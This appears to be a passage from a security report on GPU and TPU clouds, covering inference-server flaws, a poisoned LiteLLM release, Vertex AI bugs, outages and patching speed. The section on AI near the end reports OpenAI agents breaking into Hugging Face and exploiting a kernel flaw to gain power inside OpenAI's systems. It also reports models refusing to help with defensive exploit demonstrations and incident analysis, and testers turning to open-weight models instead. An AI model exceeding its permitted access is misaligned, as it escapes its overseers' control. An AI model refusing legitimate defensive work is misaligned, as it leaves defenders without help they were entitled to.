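Fixing a flaw in one program does not fix copies of the same code in others. After vLLM's developers changed their program, SGLang's users still needed a separate fix. The flaws also had separate CVEs or none, so a scan for vLLM's CVE would not have found SGLang's copy. The severity scores were a poor guide too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

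Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. But ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, and Oligo says only that some of these connections clearly belonged to working inference servers.

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published two more cases of this pattern in SGLang, in which a stranger could send it a malicious pickled message. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* reports that the company's researcher found more than 20 uses of pickle's loading function in the code. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to the reports before publication, but version 0.5.10 later fixed both flaws. The flaws affected only tenants who had turned on certain optional features, and Orca knew of no attacks.

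CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on July 16, describes another vulnerability, again in an optional feature and with no patch available. By then the maintainers had begun replacing pickle, but SGLang still used it by default.

Installation instructions can also spread a weakness. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes a further flaw in a part of SGLang that, by default, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Every serving example in the official installation guide changes that setting to accept connections from anywhere, so a tenant who followed the guide was less safe than one who kept the default.

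### Flaws that an ordinary request can trigger

Blocking outside access to internal connections would have stopped strangers from exploiting Ray's Jobs API or ShadowMQ. But a public inference service has to accept its customers' prompts, so a flaw in how it handles them is harder to shield.

vLLM had such a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, which became public on February 2, 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an attacker could send a link to a malicious video to a server running a model that accepts video. An error message revealed where the program kept things in memory, which undid the protection that scrambling normally gives. A mistake in the video-decoding software then let the attacker run commands on the server. vLLM's developers had not written the faulty decoder. It came with outside libraries that many other programs use.

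A standard vLLM installation has no login, and according to GitLab's advisory, the attack may still be possible even when an API key is required. Orca Security (2026) found no publicly confirmed exploitation at the time and urged users to install version 0.14.1.

When vLLM loads a model from Hugging Face, it can also run code supplied by the model's author, though users can forbid this. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* explains that vLLM 0.14.1 ignored the prohibition for two families of models, so a tenant who loaded a malicious model from either family would have run its author's code. The flaw remained because fixes for two earlier flaws had missed these parts of the program.

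Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in Nvidia's Triton server that an attacker could combine without logging in. An oversized request made Triton return an error that included the name of a private area of memory. Triton lets customers name a memory area for their own data, which saves copying, but it did not check whether the area belonged to them. An attacker who gave the private name could read and change Triton's internal data, and from there could potentially take over the server and steal models or alter their answers.

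Wiz reported three flaws in Triton on May 15, 2025, and Nvidia released a fix, version 25.07, 81 days later, on August 4. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* notes that Nvidia's announcement covered more than a dozen flaws. The three that Wiz found began in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. Other parts of Triton also use it, so a tenant could have been using it without knowing.

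The flaw in Triton is unrelated to the one in vLLM's video decoder, so a company that ran its service on both would still have had a working copy if an attacker had exploited either flaw. Using different products helps, provided the flaw is not in code copied from one to the other or taken from the same library.

### A poisoned release of LiteLLM

The flaws described so far were accidental, but attackers can also put malicious code into a product for its users to install. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a program that gives developers a single interface to AI models from many companies. A LiteLLM gateway typically holds API keys for those models.

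The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system automatically downloaded the newest version of Trivy, which someone had tampered with. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that they believe the scanner stole the credentials for publishing new releases. The build system had kept those credentials where every step of the process could read them. Datadog Security Labs describes the theft as part of a larger campaign by a group called TeamPCP, which moved from one software project to the next.

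On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software. The malicious code collected SSH keys, passwords, and credentials for cloud services, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster with a suitable credential, it also read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a hidden program on every server.

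FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the malware. A plugin for the Cursor code editor needed LiteLLM and had installed it without the engineer asking. In the second version, the malware started whenever any Python program did. Because the malware was itself a Python program, it kept launching copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without this bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

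Sources disagree about how long the releases were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, passes on a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's incident report, published on April 2, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI controls the site and imposed the block, so its figures are probably the most accurate. The two counts imply similar rates, about 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so most of the gap between them comes from the different lengths of time.

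Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems may download a package many times and some copies may never have run. But one infected computer could hold the access keys for a whole cluster.

Accidental flaws have also exposed the same product to attack. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that about 290 (9.6 percent) accepted a default master key or required no login. A separate flaw let attackers bypass the login on hundreds of gateways. Criminals had already exploited other LiteLLM flaws to mine cryptocurrency and steal API keys, according to Microsoft research summarised in Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*.

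| | Accidental flaws in LiteLLM | Poisoned releases of LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Finds and attacks each gateway | Uploads the malicious versions once |
| Who is at risk | Tenants whose gateways he can reach | Anyone who installs those versions, even behind a firewall |
| Known scale | Hundreds of exploitable gateways | More than 119,000 downloads |
| How long new victims are possible | Until each tenant closes the gap | 2 hours and 32 minutes |
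| Effect of installing the newest version | Protects, once a fix exists | Infects |

The poisoned releases reached so many machines because users' systems downloaded them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. Tenants who had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version were safe, as were those running its official container image, which also pinned the version.

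A poisoned release is easier to stop than an accidental flaw because one organisation can block it for everyone. But PyPI's block could not recover keys the malware had already stolen.

### Who is responsible for a tenant's software?

The tenant chooses the framework, decides who can reach it and installs its updates. On a virtual machine or bare-metal server, the provider usually has no right to log in and do any of this. So when a tenant opens the dashboard of the Ray framework to the internet, the provider may have done nothing wrong.

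The software's makers are more to blame than Anyscale's position suggests. Anyscale is right that Ray has to run code, and it reasonably feared that a login would give false confidence, since an API key did not protect vLLM from the malicious video. But Oligo notes that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged users to open the dashboard to every network. Anyscale reported in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* that its own hosted clusters had authentication and were unaffected, and it announced a free tool for finding exposed clusters. Many users of the open-source version were AI specialists with little security training, and they would have been safer if Ray had restricted access by default.

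Providers can also make these mistakes less likely by blocking incoming connections until a tenant asks for them and keeping the frameworks in their ready-made images up to date. This protects the providers too. An attacker who takes over a tenant's Ray cluster or inference server has the same position inside the provider as a paying customer, without having given a name or a credit card, so careful checks on new customers don't keep him out. From there he can try an old container toolkit flaw or look for an open BMC network.

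## Google's TPUs as a single-operator platform

Google designs its TPUs, writes the software that controls them and runs most of the machines that contain them. A flaw in that software therefore mainly affects Google's service rather than dozens of competing providers. TPU jobs also run without Nvidia's driver or container toolkit, so an attacker who takes over a tenant's job will not find either there. But one mistake by Google can reach all its regions, and its TPU tenants still use much of the same software as GPU tenants.

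### What a TPU tenant uses

A TPU is more specialised than a GPU. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the chip contains thousands of small units that multiply and add, and each passes its result to the next without going through memory. An ordinary processor in the host server runs the operating system and feeds data to the TPU.

Google rents out TPUs through TPU VMs, which are Linux virtual machines with direct access to the chips. Tenants log in through SSH and have full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. They can also use TPUs through Google's Kubernetes service or Vertex AI, Google's managed platform for training and running models.

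Tenants write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. A compiler called XLA translates the arithmetic into instructions for the chip. According to the documentation page *TPU Monitoring Library*, Google's libtpu package contains this compiler, the TPU's drivers and networking libraries, and the runtime that executes the compiled code.

| Layer | Main developer | Also used on GPU clouds? |
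|---|---|---|
| Inference servers (vLLM, SGLang) | Open-source projects | Yes |
| Frameworks (PyTorch, JAX) | Open-source projects, begun at Meta and Google | Yes |
| XLA compiler | Open-source project, begun at Google | Yes, for some jobs |
| libtpu, including the driver | Google | No |
| Linux, Kubernetes and the KVM hypervisor | Open-source projects | Yes |
| Host processor | Intel, AMD or Google | Yes, if from Intel or AMD |
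| TPU chip and the links between chips | Google | No |

A company that moves from GPUs to TPUs avoids flaws in Nvidia's driver and toolkit, but not necessarily flaws in the software it installs itself. vLLM can run PyTorch models on TPUs without changes to their code, and a mistake in how it reads a customer's video would probably be present on either chip. But LMSYS (2026), the group where SGLang began, describes a separate TPU version of SGLang built on JAX, which may not contain every flaw in the original.

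Google is increasing the overlap to attract more customers. Google's *TorchTPU* describes software meant to let developers move existing PyTorch programs to TPUs by changing one setting.

TPU tenants share less hardware than many GPU tenants do. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* lists no virtual machine with less than one whole chip, so two tenants never have data in the same TPU's memory at once. A TPU7x virtual machine takes up an entire host server. Most virtual machines on the older v6e take up half a server, so another tenant could presumably be using the other half, with the hypervisor as the main barrier.

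### What one operator can fix, and what it can break

On August 7, 2026, Google announced that it had fixed a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that could have let a tenant escape from a virtual machine (CVE-2026-64561). Google patched all its affected Intel and AMD hosts while customers' virtual machines kept running, according to Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins*. It told companies that run their own KVM servers to install a fix as soon as their Linux supplier released one. The notice does not mention TPUs, but the TPU7x, v6e and v5p all have Intel or AMD hosts, so their tenants presumably benefited too.

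The same central control makes some flaws more dangerous. In September 2026 Google Cloud disclosed a flaw, which it had fixed in June, in Application Integration, a non-AI service for connecting business programs (CVE-2026-19759). A logged-in customer could have used it to send commands from Google's internal production network under a privileged identity. Google has not explained what those commands could have reached, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw or that it would have given access to TPUs.

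### The outage of June 12, 2025

Google has already had a worldwide failure that no attacker caused. The best account is Google's own incident report. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout stopped working properly during the outage, reproduces the report in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and has stayed within their quota. Each region runs its own copy, but the copies read policy data that Google replicates worldwide almost instantly.

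On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The gradual release did not reveal the fault, because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, Google added a policy with blank fields, which reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

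Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In one large American region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because all the restarting copies overloaded the database they depended on. Some products took longer, and BTW Media reports that the outage lasted more than seven hours and affected over 50 services, including Vertex AI and Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service. Google's public status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

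The outage shows an advantage and a risk of having one operator. Google's engineers could find and disable the fault in under an hour without waiting for a supplier, but tenants who had spread their work over several Google regions still lost access to services in all of them. An intruder who could insert policy data might have caused the same crash deliberately.

Google promised to send such data out gradually and to keep new features off by default. It also said Service Control would "fail open", letting requests through if a check broke. Failing open is sensible for quota checks but would be dangerous for permission checks, because an attacker could get past a check by crashing it.

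A power failure in London on October 20, 2026 spread much less. According to Google Cloud (2026), an underground cable fault cut off a building's only active power feed, and the emergency generators did not start because their controllers detected voltage on a second feed that staff had disconnected for repairs. The standby controller ran the same logic as the main one, so it failed in the same way. The outage lasted just over six hours and caused delays and errors for customers elsewhere in the London region, but it did not take down Google's other regions. Distance between data centres protects against a broken cable, but faulty data that Google copies to all of them can still cause failures everywhere.

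### Flaws in Vertex AI

Outside researchers have found many flaws in Vertex AI. Those described below were in accounts, storage, notebooks and network software, and none was in a TPU.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two vulnerabilities in November 2024 under the name *ModeLeak*. The first involved custom training jobs, which ran under a "service agent", an account with very broad permissions. The researchers used this account to reach all the data services in a project (The Hacker News, 2024). The second let a poisoned model, once a customer had deployed it, copy the other fine-tuned models in the same project. Google fixed both, according to SC Media.

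Broad permissions again put customer data at risk in 2026. VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* explains that an AI agent running on Vertex AI could obtain its service agent's credentials and use them to read other data in the customer's project. Unit 42, which found the weakness, reports that Google responded by documenting more clearly how the platform uses such accounts. Google also recommends that customers replace the default account with a restricted one (Security Point Break, 2026), which leaves much of the work of limiting permissions to them.

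Those flaws mostly endangered one customer's own project. Others crossed from one customer to another:

- In September 2025, some customers received responses meant for others. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform blame internal proxies, programs that pass requests along, for mixing up answers from models such as Claude and Llama (CVE-2025-11915). Google's Gemini models were unaffected. Google discovered the problem on September 23 and fixed it in stages by September 28.
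- In February 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments that let an outsider steal or poison models and run code in another customer's environment (CVE-2026-2473). The cause was predictable names for storage areas, according to another of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, and version 1.133.0 fixed it.
- Tenable (2026) reported that an attacker could take over another customer's Google Cloud account through Vertex AI Workbench, a notebook service, if the victim did very little to help.

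The storage mistake soon turned up in another part of the same software. In June 2026, Unit 42 reported that when a customer uploaded a model without specifying a storage area, Vertex AI's Python toolkit built a name from the project's ID and region, but did not check who owned the storage area with that name. An attacker could create that storage area first, receive the victim's model and quickly replace it with a malicious one, which Google's servers would then run for the victim. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Google fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0 and that Unit 42 had seen no attacks.

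Although Google runs the whole platform, customers install this toolkit on their own computers, so Google cannot update it for them.

### Are there known flaws in data-centre TPUs?

There appear to be no publicly known flaws in data-centre TPU chips or libtpu, and no publicly known cases of one tenant reaching another through a TPU.

TPUXtract, a 2025 attack by Kurian, Dubey, Yaman and Aysu, uses the electromagnetic signals of a chip running a neural network to work out the network's structure, such as the type and size of its layers. The attack was carried out on an Edge TPU, a small Google chip for devices such as cameras, and required physical access to the chip, which a tenant who rents a TPU over the internet does not have. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which cites the attack, is also about protecting Edge TPUs.

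TPUs should have fewer flaws that let one tenant attack another than GPUs do. TPU tenants do not share a chip, so the attacks on GPU partitions and shared GPU memory have no direct equivalent. The driver comes with libtpu, which the tenant uses inside a virtual machine, so a driver flaw should not by itself expose other tenants.

Few outsiders have been able to test TPUs for security flaws. Anyone can buy an Nvidia workstation card, hammer its memory for days and take it apart, but until 2026 data-centre TPUs were available almost only as a service on Google's machines. Academic work on leaks between tenants still concentrates on GPUs. One example is *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026). Two tenants on the halves of a v6e server also share a host, so they might be able to observe each other in a similar way, but nobody seems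 to have published a test.

Google's disclosures cannot settle the matter either. None of the 23 general security bulletins that Google Cloud published between August 7 and October 28, 2026 names TPUs. Google does disclose serious flaws, but it decides when. In December 2025, it fixed a flaw in Application Integration that could let an attacker take over a customer's project, and it published the bulletin almost nine months later. Google could also repair TPU firmware without ever telling customers.

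The lack of outside testing is probably the main reason for the lack of publicly reported TPU flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Vertex AI, which anyone with an account can examine, so Google's software is not free of mistakes. Renting out whole chips is an advantage, but there is too little public evidence to show that TPUs are more secure than GPUs.

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

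Google no longer runs every TPU. It delivered the first complete systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Just Took Its AI Chip Offensive Directly to Nvidia* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that the AI company Anthropic is one of the buyers. By October, TPUs were processing requests in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

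Other companies will soon rent out TPUs. Oracle plans to offer them on its cloud in 2027, which Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*, describes as a first for a rival cloud. The investment company Blackstone is putting $5 billion into a TPU cloud that it will own jointly with Google, with 500 megawatts of capacity due in 2027, according to Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). A former Google executive runs the venture, now called Crux AI, according to the Russian-language report *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026).

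In December 2026, a small tenant who wants a TPU will almost certainly be using Google's cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself. Executives at three of the leading neoclouds rejected TPUs, according to *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* (Gardizy). *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts nearly 100 TPU customers, but this includes those who rent from Google.

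Google's eighth-generation TPUs offer bare-metal access, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, which brings the same firmware risks as renting out bare GPU servers. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first TPU for confidential computing, the 8tx, will depend on AMD host processors. A flaw in AMD's memory protection could therefore weaken confidential TPUs and GPUs at the same time.

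As TPUs spread to more operators, their security risks will become more like those of Nvidia's GPUs. A flaw in the chip, its firmware or libtpu could affect Google, Meta, Oracle and Crux AI together, and each might install the fix at a different time. More people will also be able to examine the hardware, so more reports of TPU flaws would not necessarily mean that TPUs had become less secure.

Mistakes like the one in June 2025 should do less harm to TPUs that do not depend on Google's cloud. How independent they will be is not yet public. If Google manages the machines remotely for their owners, it can patch them quickly, but its errors could also affect those sites, and attackers could use stolen Google credentials to reach them.

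## Patching speed and measures that limit the damage

When Google finds a flaw in software that only Google runs, it can write the fix and install it everywhere. Most flaws in GPU clouds take longer to fix because one company makes the faulty part and many others have to install the fix. A machine is exposed from the moment attackers can use the flaw until someone patches the machine. This exposure window can last from hours to more than a year.

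### From discovery to installation

A flaw that a well-meaning researcher discovers usually goes through five steps:

1. The researcher reports it privately to the product's maker.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and may warn selected customers.
3. The maker publishes the patch and a security bulletin, usually with a CVE.
4. Each provider tests the patch with its own hardware and software.
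5. The provider installs it on one group of machines after another.

If criminals or spies find the flaw first, the exposure window opens before any of this happens. Otherwise it usually opens at the third step, because the bulletin describes the flaw and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate it. Nanos and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders get this information on the same day.

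NVIDIA (2022) asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it has released an update or a workaround. Its bulletins give little detail, and it does not distribute exploit code. It promises no deadline, because the time it needs depends on the severity of the flaw, the product and its development schedule. For NVIDIAScape, the container toolkit flaw, 59 days passed between Nvidia's first private notice and its bulletin. Researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish, though AMD recently required one of them to wait 124 days, according to Nanos and colleagues.

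### Why GPU fleets are slow to patch

Installing a new driver normally requires stopping every program that uses the GPU, and a new kernel or firmware version usually requires a restart. A training job that runs on thousands of GPUs may have to stop if one of its servers goes offline.

Long training jobs are a weaker reason to delay security patches than they seem, because they already restart from checkpoints often and can restart for a patch too. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s for 54 days, and the job stopped 466 times, or about once every three hours, according to figures that Nanos and colleagues cite in their 2025 rating. Only 47 of the stops were for planned upgrades, and hardware failures caused many of the others.

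Tenants usually want to choose when their servers are updated, however. CoreWeave's system waits for a server to finish its work before updating the software on it. In its requirements for clouds that supply it with GPUs, NVIDIA (2026) expects tenants to be able to put off planned maintenance for at least two weeks, though the provider may shorten this to minutes in an emergency. NVIDIA adds that a tenant who waits accepts the risk. That is reasonable if the tenant has the server to itself, but on a shared server the other tenants bear the risk too.

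Patching is further delayed because software and firmware versions have to be compatible. A new driver may need new firmware, and the tenant may have to retest its framework and its own code. Preparing a rack of 72 GPUs from scratch takes at least nine hours. If an update took that long, the provider would lose about $1,900 in rent per rack at $2.99 per GPU-hour. That loss is modest, but a team that updated 100 racks one after another, around the clock, would need more than five weeks.

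A server also contains firmware from several suppliers, who release fixes on different dates. A provider can restart the server less often by installing the fixes together, but the flaw that became public first then stays unpatched the longest. Some fixes, such as those for AMI's BMC firmware, have to go through the server manufacturer before they reach the provider.

If tenants manage their own drivers, a provider may patch everything it controls within a day and still have vulnerable drivers throughout its data centre.

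### Nvidia's early-notice programme

Under its embargo programme, Nvidia tells some providers about flaws before publishing them, on condition that they keep the information secret. Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join so that they can prepare patches in advance and offer them to customers on the day of publication. Vultr joined on their advice, according to SemiAnalysis, and its questions to AMD seem to have prompted AMD to start a similar programme.

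Nvidia's public policy mentions "targeted communications" to customers but doesn't specify which customers qualify or how much notice they get, so outsiders cannot tell how much time those customers gain.

Nvidia's requirements are stricter for Kubernetes. Providers must join the project's early-notice process, or at least be trying to. They must also patch their managed Kubernetes service before a flaw becomes public, without revealing what they are fixing.

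Early notice has less value if other people already know about the flaw. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, argues that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", because other people can find them with the same model. Nanos and colleagues report that he considers private lists for such bugs a waste of time. His view may be too strong for firmware and closed drivers, which outsiders find harder to examine than Linux. But a leak becomes more likely with each provider that joins an early-notice programme, and those left out start patching later than their competitors.

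### How many machines remain unpatched?

A simple model gives a sense of what patching speed is worth. Suppose that the share of machines still unpatched *t* days after a fix comes out is

e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

where *T* is the average number of days a machine waits for its patch.

| Days since the fix | Still unpatched if *T* is 30 days | Still unpatched if *T* is 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 87% |
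| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 14 | 63% | 14% |
| 30 | 37% | 1% |

If attackers need a month to build an exploit, the fleet that is patched faster has almost no vulnerable machines left. If they need only a day, most machines in both fleets are still vulnerable, and the provider has to rely on its other defences.

Early notice lets a provider start installing a patch sooner. Suppose a provider needs 10 days to test a patch and then installs it at the faster rate. Without notice, all its machines are still vulnerable 10 days after publication. With enough notice to finish testing before publication, only 24 percent are still vulnerable at that point.

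A shared flaw exposes every provider at the same time, and an attacker who needs only one victim can look for the slowest to patch. Suppose 20 providers each patch their whole fleet in a single step, after independent random delays that follow the same exponential distribution. If the average delay is 7 days, the chance that at least one provider is still vulnerable on day 30 is about 24 percent. If the average is 30 days, at least one is almost certain to be vulnerable then.

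These curves are illustrations, not measurements. No GPU provider appears to have published how long its fleet takes to patch. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the neoclouds that Nanos and colleagues tested. Only a handful had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

Patching on a fixed cycle gives a different curve. If many providers each patch everything on one day a month, and those days are spread evenly across the month, the unpatched share falls in a straight line, from 90 percent on day 3 to 50 percent on day 15 and zero on day 30.

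Both models underestimate how many machines stay unpatched for a long time. With *T* at 30 days, only about one machine in 8,000 would still lack a fix after nine months. Yet the testers found several providers that had not installed the fix for NVIDIAScape nine to twelve months after its release. A provider that has forgotten about a component leaves it unpatched until something else prompts a change, and an average patching time can hide such machines.

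### Is AI changing the race?

AI models can help attackers turn a published description of a vulnerability into a working exploit. Nanos and colleagues used them this way while preparing demonstrations for providers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models eventually refused to help, so the testers wrote the code by hand or with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 often refused too, and DeepSeek V4 sometimes produced code that did not work as intended. The models helped, but experienced people still had to direct them and check their output.

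The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also exploited a known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain more power inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI described the flaw as public and recent, and Nanos and colleagues guess that it was one published on May 23. If so, OpenAI's machines had gone without the fix for more than six weeks.

Refusals can slow defenders down as well. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because Anthropic's Claude models would not help.

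Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018. They give no unit, so readers can't tell from this figure how much faster providers need to patch.

Defenders are using AI to find large numbers of software flaws. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives companies access to its Mythos models to search their own software, and Anthropic itself scans open-source projects. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

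Open-source maintainers have not patched flaws as quickly as they are found. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, or 6 percent, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By November 2, the totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or 12 percent, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated a much lower rate of 0.8 percent. Of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic had announced, only 202 were marked as fixed in its ledger, the public list of its reports. But maintainers could hardly have fixed most of the 26,153, because those findings had not yet reached them. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure of how quickly maintainers work, while VulnCheck's figure is a better measure of the whole project's progress.

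The first bottleneck is checking whether the flaws are real. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. The second bottleneck is the maintainers' time. They had acknowledged 3,635 reports but patched only about a sixth of that number.

All these counts are rough. In June, VulnCheck found cases where a patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report, which suggests that someone else had found the flaw first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell in November because many reports turned out to be duplicates. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

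Nanos and colleagues looked at the number of CVEs per quarter in software that GPU clouds run, namely the Nvidia driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker (a common container program). By August 2026 they had found no clear rise. The Linux kernel was heading for a monthly record for CVEs in August, but June had been about average, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

They did find increases elsewhere. The number of CVEs published by companies in Project Glasswing rose significantly over a year, relative to similar companies outside it. CVE counts also rose sharply across Nvidia's and AMD's wider collections of AI software. Neither result proves that AI was the cause. Glasswing members have a reason to advertise how many bugs they fix, and the analysts had tried many comparisons before finding one that showed an effect. Nvidia's and AMD's software was changing quickly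 and gaining users, which tends to produce more bugs and more reports.

### Why flaws, exploits and breaches do not rise together

A CVE count measures how many flaws people have found and published. It can rise sharply without any program becoming less safe, because most of the flaws were there already. Google's Chrome team, for example, recently found a serious bug that had been in the browser for 13 years, but the statistics count it only in the year it was found.

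The number of CVEs can also stay flat while people find more flaws, because reviewers overwhelmed with reports may fall behind and a CVE takes at least a week to appear. Nanos and colleagues considered whether developers now skip the CVE process and just publish the fix, but found no sign that they do.

Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. According to a brief from the think tank Atlantic Council (2026), the US government's main vulnerability database contained 339,010 flaws in March 2026. Its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited contained 1,551, fewer than 1 in 200. The number of exploited flaws is certainly higher than that, since many attacks go unnoticed. Still, if AI doubled the number of known flaws and attackers kept using the same ones, the number of exploited flaws would not change.

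One exploit can lead to no breaches or to a hundred, depending on who has patched and what other defences are in place. A stolen password can cause a breach without any software flaw, as the Fireworks credentials did at Uber. Discovering more flaws could even reduce breaches if providers installed the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws.

There is therefore good evidence that AI has made it easier to find flaws and to exploit published ones, but much weaker evidence that this has already caused more breaches of GPU clouds through unpatched software. Providers should still act before the evidence is clearer. If exploits start to arrive on day 3 instead of day 30, the slower fleet in the model has 90 percent of its machines exposed instead of 37 percent.

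### What each defence would have stopped

No provider can patch instantly, so providers also need measures that limit what an attacker can do with an unpatched flaw or a stolen key. The cases in the earlier sections are a practical test of six common measures.

| Measure | Would have stopped or limited | Would have missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines around containers | Container toolkit escapes reaching other tenants | Attackers who control the hypervisor, as at NHN Cloud | Some lost speed, and a hypervisor to maintain |
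| Dedicated servers | Attacks through a shared GPU or kernel | Faults in shared networks, storage and dashboards | A small tenant pays for GPUs it does not need |
| Separate management network | Strangers collecting BMC password codes over the internet | Commands from a server to its own BMC | Extra equipment, and slower access for staff |
| Firmware reset between tenants | Cloudborne's change to a BMC, and altered DPU software | Attacks during the same rental | Idle time between rentals |
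| Narrow credentials | The dashboard key that could read every tenant's data | Flaws that need no credential | More administration, and jobs that fail when a key expires |
| Staged updates | A faulty update crashing every site at once | Faults that stay hidden during the rollout | Security fixes arrive later |

Narrow credentials would probably have helped in more of the known breaches than any other measure. The key that someone used to log in to Uber's systems would have been much less useful to them if it had worked only from Fireworks' own network. At NHN Cloud, separate administrator credentials for each data centre might have confined the intruders to the one in Gwangju.

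NVIDIA requires the clouds it uses to support short-lived credentials for software and multi-factor authentication for staff. High-risk actions need two people, so one stolen staff account should not be enough to carry them out. Because these rules can hinder staff during an overnight failure, NVIDIA allows a temporary emergency login, which the provider must record and review afterwards.

Virtual machines are the best-tested defence against container flaws, and they protected Azure's other tenants. The loss of speed is usually small. In 2025 tests by Nanos and colleagues, loading PyTorch typically took about 1.8 seconds, but it took 8 to 10 seconds at several providers, particularly those with complicated virtual machines. This delay is noticeable to a programmer who restarts a notebook all day, but negligible in a week-long training run.

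A tenant on a dedicated server shares it with no one else. This costs nothing extra for a large tenant that fills its servers anyway, but a tenant who needs one H100 would have to rent all eight in the server, which raises the price from $2.99 to about $24 an hour. CoreWeave never puts two customers on one machine, and its clusters cost roughly 10 to 15 percent more than those of competing neoclouds. Customers pay that premium partly for reliability and support.

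A separate management network leaves open the paths from a server to its own BMC and from one BMC to another. CoreWeave closes both by switching off the channels between the operating system and the BMC and by stopping BMCs from communicating with each other. Nvidia requires providers to turn off IPMI and to let staff reach BMCs only through a specially protected gateway. If that gateway fails during an outage, staff may be locked out of the machines they need to repair, so a provider needs a tested spare.

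The share of server time spent resetting firmware depends mostly on how often tenants change. A one-hour reset would add about 0.14 percent to the time a server is occupied for a month-long rental, but would double the time for a one-hour rental. Providers of short rentals therefore have the strongest reason to skip the reset, even though their machines change tenants most often. Giving short-term customers virtual machines instead of bare servers avoids most of the problem. CoreWeave also has components report signed measurements of their firmware before they accept work, which can reveal tampering that a failed reset left behind.

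Staged updates slow down patching. Suppose a provider installs a fix on 1 percent of its machines, waits two days, installs it on another 10 percent and waits two more days. The remaining 89 percent are still vulnerable on day 4. For an urgent flaw, the provider can shorten each wait to an hour or two, which is still long enough to catch an update that crashes machines immediately.

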